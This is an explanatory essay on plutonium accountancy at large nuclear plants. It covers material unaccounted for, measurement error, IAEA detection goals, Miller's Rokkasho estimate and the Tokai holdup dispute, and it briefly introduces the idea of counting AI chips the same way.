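# Material unaccounted for at large nuclear plants and what it implies for counting AI chips

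## Plutonium balances, measurement error and the IAEA's detection goals

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount its operator finds when it stops to measure. At the largest plants, this difference can exceed the amount needed for a bomb even when nobody has taken anything. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, and a large one handles several tonnes of plutonium a year as solution and powder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states do not turn the material into weapons, treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for an explosive device. It expects a reprocessing plant to close its plutonium account with a standard error of about 1%, which for 5 tonnes is 50 kg, or about six bombs' worth. An honest operator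 with good instruments may therefore be unable to tell whether several bombs' worth of plutonium is missing.

The IAEA cannot rely on the operator's word, because the state behind the operator may be diverting the material. It has to reach its own judgement from measurements that contain error. People outside the nuclear industry are now interested in this problem too, because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have governments count AI chips much as inspectors count plutonium.

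### The balance equation

An operator divides a plant into material balance areas, measures whatever crosses the boundary of each, and from time to time takes a physical inventory of what lies inside. IAEA (2022), in the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary*, gives the balance for the period between two inventories in a form equivalent to this:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

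The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a hypothetical plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg in spent fuel and ships out 990 kg as product and measured waste. Its book inventory is 130 kg. If the staff then measure 124 kg, MUF is 6 kg. If they measure 133 kg, MUF is −3 kg, and the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

Ordinary measurement error can explain the second case, because all four terms are measurements and each can come out high or low. If the operator slightly underestimates the receipts or overestimates the closing inventory, MUF falls and may drop below zero. MUF also depends on holdup, the plutonium that stays in pipes and vessels after staff have emptied the process. The operator has to estimate holdup from models that are less exact than ordinary measurements. Unmeasured losses, clerical mistakes and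 theft also contribute to MUF.

### Random error, systematic error and sigma MUF

The standard error of MUF, or sigma MUF, indicates how far MUF is likely to be from zero when no material has been diverted. To calculate it, an analyst has to separate random error from systematic error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so highs and lows partly cancel. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements. For example, a badly calibrated instrument may read 0.5% high on every batch, and repeating the measurement does not reduce the error. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, insist on separating the two because they add up differently when measurements are summed.

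For n batches of m kilograms each, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s, the variance of the total is

σ² = n(mr)² + (nms)²

The random part of the standard error grows with the square root of the number of batches, and the systematic part grows in proportion to the total. Suppose the plant above measures its material with the following errors, which are invented for this example.

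| Term | Amount | Random error of the total | Systematic error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 100 batches of 10 kg | 1.0 kg (1% per batch) | 5.0 kg (0.5%) |
| Shipments | 99 batches of 10 kg | 0.5 kg (0.5% per batch) | 3.0 kg (0.3%) |
| Opening inventory | 120 kg | 1.5 kg, both sorts together | |
| Closing inventory | 124 kg | 1.5 kg, both sorts together | |

If these errors are independent, their squares add up to about 39.8, and sigma MUF is the square root of that, 6.3 kg. Most of it comes from the 5 kg systematic error on the receipts, even though the random error of a single batch is twice as large as the systematic error in percentage terms. If the plant processed ten times as many batches, the random error on receipts would rise only from 1 to 3.2 kg, while the systematic error would rise from 5 to 50 kg.

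Systematic errors would matter less if the same instrument measured the plutonium entering and leaving the plant, because a shared bias largely cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. Reprocessing plants get little of this benefit because the plutonium arrives in a highly radioactive solution of dissolved fuel and leaves in purified form, and the operator measures the two with different methods.

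The invented plant's sigma MUF, about 0.6% of throughput, is lower than the 1% IAEA reference value given in the opening paragraph. The agency drew up its reference values in the 1970s from operating experience: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a critical paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, puts the inventory difference (another name for MUF) at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. This figure is for MUF itself, while the IAEA's is for the expected error in it, but the two are of the same order, roughly as one would expect if measurement error explains most of the MUF.

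### One threshold, two ways to be wrong

An inspector who sees a MUF of 6 kg has to decide whether measurement error could account for it. Inspectors usually start by assuming that nothing is missing, in which case MUF follows a normal curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of sigma MUF. They also set a threshold in advance, above which they investigate. A threshold of 1.645 times sigma MUF leaves 5% of the curve above it, and this 5% is the false-alarm probability. A plant with nothing missing that closes one balance a year would therefore cross the threshold about once in twenty years. For the invented plant the threshold is 10.4 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg raises no alarm.

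Now let someone remove 8 kg in the course of the year. The whole curve moves up by 8 kg, but its centre still lies below the threshold, and MUF exceeds 10.4 kg only about 35% of the time. That 35% is the detection probability. To raise it to 95%, the loss has to put the centre of the curve another 1.645 sigma above the threshold, which takes a loss of about 21 kg, twice the threshold. (At a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year, the corresponding figure is about 246 kg.)

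Lowering the threshold catches more losses but also raises more false alarms against honest operators. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, which the IAEA gives as an example in its definitions, the threshold rises to 14.7 kg and the chance of detecting the missing 8 kg falls to about 15%. False alarms at a plutonium plant are disruptive because staff may have to stop the process, clean it out and measure again while a government answers questions about a possible weapon. Frequent balances make false alarms more likely. Under near-real-time accountancy, which calculates a balance weekly or monthly, twelve independent tests a year at 5% each would give an honest plant a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The only way to improve both probabilities in a single balance is to reduce sigma MUF. Detecting an 8 kg loss with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm probability would require a sigma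 MUF of 2.4 kg.

These calculations treat sigma MUF as known, but in practice it has to be estimated. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom work at the IAEA, explain that inspectors use detectors in plants where conditions vary and containers differ from those used for calibration. As a result, when inspectors and operators measure the same items, the errors can be larger than a step-by-step analysis of the instrument predicts. If the true sigma MUF of the invented plant were 8 kg instead of 6.3 kg, the 10.4 kg threshold would produce false alarms about 10% of the time. An operator can also make a real loss harder to detect by overstating the errors, which raises the threshold. The IAEA guards against this by comparing each plant's sigma MUF with its reference values.

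A small MUF does not prove that nothing was removed, either. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a removal. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps truthful records and relies on sigma MUF being large enough to mask the loss. In "diversion into D", the operator removes material but leaves the records unchanged, so a half-empty drum still counts as full. The books then balance, and an inspector can find the loss only by measuring the drum. Unless someone verifies the waste, an operator can also bring MUF to an innocent-looking value by overstating how much plutonium was thrown away.

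### The IAEA's quantity and timeliness goals

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The standard agreement states the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" but gives no numbers. An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed numbers in 1977. According to Cochran, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

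A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining. The agency bases its time goals on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components if its workshops were ready and it had already practised the process.

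| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

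The wait in the last row is long because such uranium is "indirect-use" material, which a state would have to enrich further, or irradiate to produce plutonium, to make a weapon. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" materials, which need neither step.

The IAEA wrote in *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1980) that it usually sought a detection probability of 90% or higher, most often 95%. That goal is customarily paired with a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

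Cochran thinks these goals are too lax. His organisation estimates that a fission weapon needs between 1 and 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the yield and the maker's skill, and wants the 8 kg threshold cut to about 1 kg. He is also puzzled that the agency allows itself a month to detect the loss of plutonium metal, which could be made into bomb components in ten days. He thinks even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy to work, and says that inspections have been less frequent than the goals imply. The dispute over the 8 kg threshold matters less for large reprocessing plants, because an annual balance with a sigma MUF of 50 kg already cannot reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, and a stricter goal would only widen the shortfall.

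The 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantities unchanged. The 2001 edition had an entry that listed the time goals of one month, three months and one year. The corresponding chapter of the 2022 edition has no such entry, although the entry on inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals". The 2022 edition also describes a graded scale of detection probability for sampling, with low, medium and high levels of 20%, 50% and 90%.

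These edits reflect a change in what the IAEA wants to know about a country. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a study of safeguards culture, trace this change in stages from the system's early development to the "State-level concept" in use today. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared plants. Then undeclared nuclear work came to light in states that had accepted full safeguards, the best-known being Iraq. These cases made it clear that even perfect accounts at a declared plant can't show whether a hidden one exists. The IAEA gained wider rights of access through an additional protocol in 1997. In the following decade, it began to write a separate approach for each state, based on an analysis of the routes the state could take to acquire one significant quantity and on factors such as its fuel cycle and record of cooperation.

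The older rules prescribed the same inspection effort for every plant of a given type, on the assumption that any state might be able to finish a weapon. Under the newer approach, a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within some period, can vary with the state and the route. Where the IAEA has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect certain plants less intensively and allow itself more time. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2017), the guidelines still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each facility and state, but the agency's annual implementation report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them, so outsiders lost one way to check performance. A state's good record does not reduce sigma MUF, which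 depends on the instruments and the throughput.

### Bulk material, items and AI chips

Sigma MUF arises only for material in bulk form. The IAEA uses this term for liquids, gases and powders, and it also covers fuel pellets if nobody identifies them individually. Material is in item form if an inspector can identify each unit, as with fuel assemblies or drums. In a reactor or a store where every item stays intact, accounting means counting the items and matching them to a record. MUF should then be exactly zero, and any other value points to a mistake or a missing item that someone has to explain.

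Item accounting still involves some statistics, because inspectors rarely examine every item. If the IAEA accepts a probability β of missing every defective item among N, it samples n = N(1 − β^(1/D)) items, where D is the smallest number a diverter would have to tamper with to obtain the goal amount. If a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter needs four cans for 8 kg, and an inspector who wants a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four has to open 438. The uncertainty comes from the unopened cans and, unlike a calibration error in a tank of plutonium solution, can be removed with more work.

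States might want to count AI chips because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them for training and use, and because few companies can make them. A count could help a government enforce export controls, judge how much computing power a rival has, or check compliance with a treaty that caps the chips each party may hold. Since chips differ greatly in power, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a number of H100s, the data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format and its predecessor, the A100, about 312 trillion, so 1,000 A100s equal roughly 315 H100-equivalents. The ratio changes with the number format and with whether the analyst also considers memory speed, so two analysts who agree on every chip in a building can still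 report different totals.

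## Why an annual balance at an 800-tonne plant cannot show an 8 kg loss

The best-known estimate of how much plutonium a large reprocessing plant could lose unnoticed comes from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, written for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington. Miller used the example of the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, with a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He found that about 246 kg of plutonium would have to go missing before inspectors could rely on an annual balance to show it. Critics of the IAEA still use this estimate. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, compared it with the following fifteen years of experience. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle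 Facilities?*, repeated it after finding no progress in reducing the measurement error behind it.

### How two error rates produce 246 kg

Miller's number is an expected accountancy capability, or E: the smallest loss that a balance detects with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. The calculation follows the same steps as for the invented plant, but leaves the two error rates open. If an inspector accepts a probability α of a false alarm and β of missing a real loss, the threshold sits z(α) standard errors above zero and the loss a further z(β) above that, where z(α) is the point on the normal curve with a share α of the area above it. This gives

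E = [z(α) + z(β)] × sigma MUF

With both error rates at 5%, each z is 1.645 and E is 3.29 times sigma MUF.

Miller put the measurement error at 1% of throughput, the IAEA's value for reprocessing plants. Spent fuel from 800 tonnes a year contains roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium, so sigma MUF is just under 75 kg and E is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. The exact plutonium content makes little difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) gave Rokkasho's design output as up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, which would raise E to 263 kg. The choice of error rates matters somewhat more. E falls to 219 kg if the inspector accepts 90% detection, and rises to 297 kg if the inspector requires a 1% false-alarm rate.

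Lyman writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that one had happened. This runs together E and the alarm threshold, which is only half as large, at 123 kg. A MUF of 130 kg would already set off the alarm. What 246 kg describes is the inspector's position before the balance, when he asks how large a loss he could expect to catch 19 times out of 20. Smaller losses have some chance of detection too, as the normal curve shows for a sigma MUF of 75 kg and a 5% false-alarm rate:

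| Plutonium removed in the year | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (1 significant quantity) | 6% |
| 40 kg (5) | 13% |
| 80 kg (10) | 28% |
| 123 kg (15) | 50% |
| 246 kg (31) | 95% |

Taking 8 kg, about one bomb's worth, raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. An alarm is therefore very weak evidence that 8 kg is missing, and the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that it is not.

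Lyman also objects to the 5% false-alarm rate. He argues that people have accepted far more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of September 2001, and that nuclear plants could tolerate more false alarms as well. Allowing more false alarms would help at a plant where sigma MUF is already close to the 2.4 kg needed to detect an 8 kg loss, but not at one where it is 75 kg. To catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time there, the inspector would have to set the threshold at about −115 kg, so the alarm would sound unless the plant seemed to have gained more than 115 kg of plutonium. Even if no plutonium had been taken, the alarm would sound in about 94 years out of 100.

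To bring E down to 8 kg without more false alarms, the operator of a plant this size would need to close the whole balance to within about 0.03% of throughput, which is about thirty times tighter than the IAEA's expected value.

### Why scale causes the trouble

A bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium whether a plant handles 800 kg a year or 8,000, but the measurement error grows with the flow. *Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities* (McSween, Johnston and colleagues, 1975), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this relationship using a model of a 1,500-tonne reprocessing plant based on the one then under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina. As throughput rises, systematic error increases the total error in kilograms, but the total error falls as a percentage of throughput, partly because the inventory error becomes small relative to the flow.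 A large plant can therefore have a smaller percentage error than a small one and still be an easier place to hide the loss of 8 kg.

Cochran (1998), in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards*, calculated the figures for the Tokai plant in Japan, one of the smallest reprocessing plants in the West. It handled about 90 tonnes of fuel a year, with an average plutonium content of 0.9%. A 1% error is about 8 kg of plutonium, which puts E at roughly 27 kg. Although the plant is nearly ten times smaller than Rokkasho, an inspector would still catch the loss of a single significant quantity only about a quarter of the time. With a 1% error, E stays within 8 kg only if a plant separates no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

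Fuel fabrication plants can do better because they start with purified plutonium powder, which staff can weigh. In *Design Features to Facilitate IAEA Safeguards at Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plants*, Harms, Mullen and colleagues (1981) modelled a plant that turned 1,536 kg of plutonium a year into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Using measurement errors from an operating plant, they calculated a sigma MUF of 2.96 kg, or 0.19% of throughput. Systematic errors accounted for about 94% of the variance. For simplicity, the table below applies the same 0.19% to a smaller and a larger fuel plant, though the percentage would be a little higher at the small plant and lower at the large one.

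| Plant | Plutonium per year | Sigma MUF | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication, typical size in 1981 | 500 kg | 1.0 kg | 3 kg |
| Fuel fabrication, modelled by Harms and colleagues | 1,536 kg | 3.0 kg | 10 kg |
| Fuel fabrication, large | 8,000 kg | 15 kg | 51 kg |
| Reprocessing, Tokai | 810 kg | 8 kg | 27 kg |
| Reprocessing, Rokkasho's design capacity | 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 246 kg |

Harms and colleagues reached much the same conclusions about plant size. Inspectors could detect an abrupt diversion of 8 kg at plants handling up to about 1,500 kg a year, provided they also checked the material in process every two weeks. At the 1,500 kg plant, they could detect a diversion spread over the year only if the operator improved its measurements. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year needed other measures in addition to accounting.

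Their study also shows that E overstates how well an inspector can detect a loss, because it describes the operator's own balance. An inspector who does not trust the operator has to remeasure a sample of the material and correct MUF for any difference, and his instruments add errors of their own. In the model, this raised the standard error from 3.0 kg to about 4.0 kg. With 200 such measurements a year, the inspector had a 60% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Increasing the number of measurements from 186 to 436 raised the probability only from 60% to 65%. Inspectors in a store can keep improving their chances by opening more cans, but remeasuring more material soon stops helping because the calibration errors of the instruments remain.

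Adding up the balances over several years doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone removes 8 kg a year for ten years, or 80 kg in total, from a plant with a sigma MUF of 75 kg. If the errors were purely random, the standard error of the ten-year total would grow only to about 240 kg, so the loss would slowly become easier to detect. If the same bias persists for the whole decade, the standard error grows to 750 kg and the loss is as hard to detect as it was in the first year. In *Data*, a commentary on Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center warned against taking comfort from a MUF below 8 kg. It argued that the expected error in the accounts mattered more, and that small annual differences could add up to more than a significant quantity over several years.

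One could also divide the plant into smaller material balance areas, each with a smaller sigma MUF, as the IAEA does when it applies its goals. Cochran replies that a state, or insiders working together, can take a little from several areas at once. The loss in each area may then stay well within that area's error even though the total is enough for a weapon.

With shorter balance periods, less plutonium flows through the plant between inventories, so the flow error is smaller. But a conventional inventory means stopping the plant and emptying it, which Kuperman and colleagues say takes about a week at a large facility. Regulations required an inventory of the separations area every six months. McSween and colleagues estimated that quarterly inventories would cost $25 million a year in lost production, a penalty they called "extremely high". They also found that more frequent inventories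 stop helping once most of the remaining error comes from the inventory itself. The obvious alternative was to calculate weekly balances while the plant kept running, which engineers later tested at Barnwell.

### Where the error comes from

A reprocessing plant measures most of its plutonium in tanks. The operator measures the volume of solution, has a laboratory analyse a sample for its plutonium concentration, and multiplies volume by concentration. Each step can introduce errors, and the balance must also include the plutonium in waste and in the plant at the start and end of the period.

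Operators have to measure the volume of plutonium solution remotely because they cannot approach the tank. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes the method used at a Japanese conversion plant that receives purified solution in batches of about 55 kg of plutonium. Air bubbles slowly out of tubes that end at different depths in the tank. The operator calculates the density and height of the liquid from the pressure needed to push the bubbles out, then converts height into volume using an earlier calibration with a known weight of water. The solution and the tank both expand when warm, and the bubbles and the column of air in the tubes shift the pressure readings slightly. Any such effect that the operator doesn't correct for biases the measurement of every batch.

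The Japanese engineers first assumed a systematic error of 0.2% and a random error of 0.3% in measuring volume, following the International Target Values, which are benchmarks for what laboratories and plants should be able to achieve. On those assumptions, volume errors accounted for over half of the uncertainty in the plant's balance.

The fuel plant of Harms and colleagues weighs material instead of measuring its volume, and weighing is far more accurate. By their figures, the scales account for about 4% of the total variance, sampling for 31% and chemical analysis for 64%. Sampling contributes so much because powders and pellets are not uniform. The staff characterised a batch of 200 trays of pellets by analysing one pellet from each of five trays, and if those five pellets differ consistently from the rest, every tray in the batch gets the wrong value. Well-mixed solution should vary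 less. An inspector who copies the operator's sampling method also copies its bias, so their measurements can agree perfectly while both are wrong.

Waste added almost nothing to the uncertainty in that model, because only 0.4 kg of plutonium a year went into waste. Reprocessing plants discard more, some of it stuck to the hulls (the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel) and some in sludges and liquid waste. Cochran cites the chief engineer of the Russian reprocessing plant at Mayak as saying that about 1% of its plutonium ended up in waste. At Rokkasho's design capacity, the same share would be 75 kg a year. If waste detectors had the 8% long-term systematic error that Harms and colleagues assumed for drums, the uncertainty from waste alone would be 6 kg, more than twice the uncertainty the entire balance could have if E were to be 8 kg. American laboratories developed better neutron counters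 for waste drums, but Kuperman and colleagues say that these still perform poorly on material that is dilute, contaminated and uneven, as most waste is.

The inventory error depends on how much material is in the plant on the day of the count, not on how much has passed through since the last one. If the opening and closing stocks are similar and staff measure both in the same way, much of the shared bias cancels. Material inside the process is harder to measure. In the model fuel plant, about 77 kg of plutonium was in process or in buffer storage during normal operation. Inspectors making a quick check could determine that amount to within 4.3 kg, or 2.1 kg if they weighed more containers and used better radiation measurements. Material left in the process equipment, known as holdup, later caused a long dispute at Tokai.

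### What better instruments would change

The IAEA adopted the 1% error figure long ago, and parts of the measurement have improved a great deal since. Hosoma reported that, after more than fifteen years of operation, the tank system had a systematic volume error below 0.1% and a random error below 0.15%, half the target values then in force.

At a plant handling 7,500 kg a year, a 0.1% systematic error in volume is 7.5 kg. The random error comes to only about 1 kg for the year, because errors of 0.15% per batch largely cancel over some 136 batches of 55 kg each. Even if the operator measured everything else perfectly, the volume errors would give an E of about 25 kg, or three significant quantities. Frequent recalibration could reduce this if each calibration's error were independent, but every calibration uses the same tank and reference standards, so part of the bias may remain.

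The other errors come on top. Suppose the laboratory also measured concentration to 0.1%, and the operator reached the same quality at both ends of the plant. Each flow would then have an error of about 0.14%, and the difference between them an error of 0.2% of throughput. Waste, sampling and inventory would add to that, so an error of 0.3% for the whole balance would be very good performance. Applied to Miller's calculation, it gives a much smaller E that is still far above the goal:

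| Error as share of throughput | Sigma MUF | E | Probability of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 kg | 246 kg | 6% |
| 0.3% | 22.5 kg | 74 kg | 10% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 kg | 25 kg | 28% |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |

Cutting the error by more than two-thirds would not weaken the critics' argument about one bomb's worth of material, but it would matter a good deal if a state wanted to take enough for ten or twenty.

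A reprocessing plant probably could not reach 0.3%. Hosoma's figures are for purified plutonium nitrate, but the measurement that contributes most to the uncertainty of a reprocessing balance is made earlier, when the plutonium is still mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. He puts the best accuracy of radiation detectors at 0.5 to 1.0%, and only for clean mixed-oxide product. Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001, the value Miller had used. Actual results have sometimes been worse. At Mayak, according to the chief engineer, MUF was typically 15 kg per campaign of three or four months, about 3% of throughput.

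Fuel plants have more room for improvement. When Harms and colleagues removed the sampling bias from their model and halved the main analytical errors, sigma MUF fell from 2.96 to 1.71 kg. They also recommended analysing the incoming powder and the finished pellets by the same method, so that part of the bias would cancel. They concluded that with such changes the 1,500 kg plant could meet the goal for slow diversion.

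### A goal that moved with the plant

The IAEA knew that large plants could not meet the 8 kg goal by accounting, so for a time it also used a looser one, the "accountancy verification goal". This goal was based on E, so it rose with the plant's size and measurement error. A US Congressional report quoted by Kuperman and colleagues described it as "based on a realistic assessment" of what the techniques of the day could detect. At Rokkasho's design capacity, the goal would have been 246 kg. Kuperman and colleagues saw this as lowering the standard until existing safeguards could meet it.

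The goal later disappeared, and Lyman found no mention of it in the IAEA's revised Safeguards Criteria of 1991 or its 2001 glossary. Some observers thought the agency was trying to tighten the accounting standard, since the 8 kg goal now stood without an official exception. But a stricter goal has no effect unless measurements improve, and the expected error stayed at 1%. Lyman suggests that the agency was instead hiding how poorly conventional accounting performed. That is hard to reconcile with its continued publication of the 1% figure, from which anyone can easily calculate E. In practice, the change removed the only target that openly showed governments how much plutonium an annual balance could miss.

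Miller and the IAEA differed on what the 8 kg goal is for. Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, partly to keep international safeguards credible and partly to push national accounting systems to a standard that would deter theft by insiders. By that standard, a plant with an E of 246 kg fails. The IAEA has regarded the goals as guidelines for designing safeguards, with accounting as one measure among several. In 1980 the agency suggested that where accounting fell short, inspectors might detect the diversion of a significant quantity through "a combination of measures", including containment and surveillance. On this view, E is the limit of accounting alone, and a plant should be judged by what all its safeguards together would detect. Rokkasho's designers later built a good deal of extra monitoring into the plant.

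The IAEA's position is partly right, because stolen plutonium has to leave through a door or pipe, and a seal or camera there doesn't become less sensitive as more material flows through the plant. Harms and colleagues thought this approach feasible for very large fuel plants, where few openings lead out of the building and an inspector could be present whenever someone broke a seal. Kuperman and colleagues are less hopeful about reprocessing plants, whose many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks leave large areas that cameras and seals cannot cover. The effectiveness of these measures was also hard to quantify. An inspector can calculate that an annual balance will miss an 8 kg loss 94% of the time, but in 1981 Harms and colleagues found that methods for evaluating containment and surveillance were still not fully developed. Without a comparable probability for the cameras and seals, nobody could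 say how many of the losses missed by the balance they would catch.

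## Tokai: plutonium left in equipment and lost in estimates

The detection probabilities so far assume that MUF scatters around zero when nobody has taken anything, and that inspectors know roughly how widely. Two plants at Tokai, on the Pacific coast about 100 km north of Tokyo, did not fit these assumptions. At each plant, a difference in the plutonium accounts grew in one direction for years. At the fuel plant, plutonium was collecting where staff could not measure it well. At the reprocessing plant, some plutonium bypassed the measuring tank, and the amount supposed to have arrived had been calculated but never checked by measurement. Better statistics could show that such a difference was real, but not what caused it.

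### Powder in the gloveboxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility started up in October 1988 to make mixed-oxide fuel. Its workers handled plutonium powder in 17 gloveboxes, sealed chambers with glass panels and built-in gloves, each about 3 m high and 3 to 5 m wide. Powder stuck to the equipment and settled into cracks, corners and pores. MUF grew as this residue, called holdup, accumulated.

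The designers had allowed for about 1.5 kg of holdup per box, or 25 kg in all. *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* (The Christian Science Monitor, May 1994) reports that an inspection found about 20 kg in 1990 and that the total had reached around 70 kg by 1994. Three of the boxes held 43 kg, almost ten times their allowance, while the other fourteen averaged about 2 kg each. Staff cleaned the boxes twice a year, which was not often enough.

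The operator, the state-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), noticed the problem soon after start-up. It worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to build a detector system that could estimate the plutonium in a glovebox without anyone opening it. Lyman puts the system's overall uncertainty at about 15%, due partly to measurement biases. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article from the anti-nuclear news service Nuclear Monitor, gave the official margin of error as 10% but reported that some engineers thought it could be 15%.

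If the detectors had shown 69 kg in the boxes, the plant's entire MUF in 1994, a 15% error would have been 10.4 kg, more than the 8 kg of a significant quantity. The table below assumes that 15% is the standard error and shows how large a loss would have to be for an inspector to expect to detect it (E, or 3.29 standard errors), even if every other measurement in the plant were perfect.

| Plutonium held up | Standard error at 10% | E at 10% | Standard error at 15% | E at 15% |
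|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (found in 1990) | 2.0 kg | 7 kg | 3.0 kg | 10 kg |
| 25 kg (design allowance) | 2.5 kg | 8 kg | 3.8 kg | 12 kg |
| 69 kg (1994) | 6.9 kg | 23 kg | 10.4 kg | 34 kg |

If the 15% was instead a 95% margin, the true amount could still have been 10 kg below the reading. The possible shortfall is less than 8 kg only on the most favourable assumption, a 95% margin of 10%. The table also shows that the detectors were nearly good enough for the IAEA's goal in 1990, but the same detectors were far from meeting it four years later because the delay had left more powder to measure.

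Measuring each box separately would have reduced the total error if the errors had been independent. With 43 kg in three boxes and the rest spread over fourteen, independent errors of 15% per box would combine to only about 4 kg. A bias shared by all the boxes would not cancel out. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC resisted.

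### The dispute over whether it was missing

The disagreement became public on 9 May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, released a letter asking the US Secretary of State to seek the plant's closure until PNC had cleaned out and measured the plutonium. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that 70 kg, enough for nine bombs, was "unaccounted for". The Japanese government objected the next day. "This plutonium is not 'missing' at all," said the Foreign Ministry's press secretary. "It is there." Yukiya Amano, a ministry official who later became head of the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything and hidden nothing. Another official admitted to The Christian Science Monitor that the government had not thought the matter suitable to announce.

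The IAEA took Japan's side in public. In Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, a minister cites a 25 May press release in which the IAEA said the plutonium remained under full safeguards and had never been missing or unaccounted for. Calling the plutonium unaccounted for and denying it are both defensible, depending on whether one accepts the detector readings as a measurement. If one does, the 69 kg belongs in the physical inventory and MUF falls to around zero, but sigma MUF is then at least 10 kg. Otherwise, MUF is 69 kg. Either way, an inspector could not rule out from the accounts alone that someone had removed enough plutonium for a bomb.

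Few people thought anyone had diverted the plutonium. Jinzaburo Takagi, a nuclear physicist who headed the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo and was a prominent opponent of the plutonium programme, said it was "probably not a case of diversion". But he worried that other countries could still suspect one if the IAEA could not establish where the plutonium was. The affair also came at a bad time, because Japan was among the countries pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium. North Korea responded with a statement, circulated by the IAEA, that referred to 70 kg of "undeclared plutonium" at Tokai.

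After the publicity, PNC agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder, and install new gloveboxes and better detectors, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The clean-out had accounted for roughly 60 kg, which bears out the government's claim about where most of the plutonium was. Kuperman and colleagues point out that the announcement does not establish that MUF was below 8 kg, and that even this partial answer came more than two years after the dispute became public, against a timeliness goal of one month.

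Holdup can distort the accounts long after it forms. In Japan's figures for 2004, CNIC found an apparent gain of 11.8 kg of plutonium in fuel fabrication. Most of it came from powder that had stuck to glovebox equipment over the years, which the accounts had shown as a loss until staff could measure it. The 2004 figures alone showed a surplus of more than a significant quantity, and a real loss of a few kilograms that year would have reduced that surplus and made the accounts look more normal.

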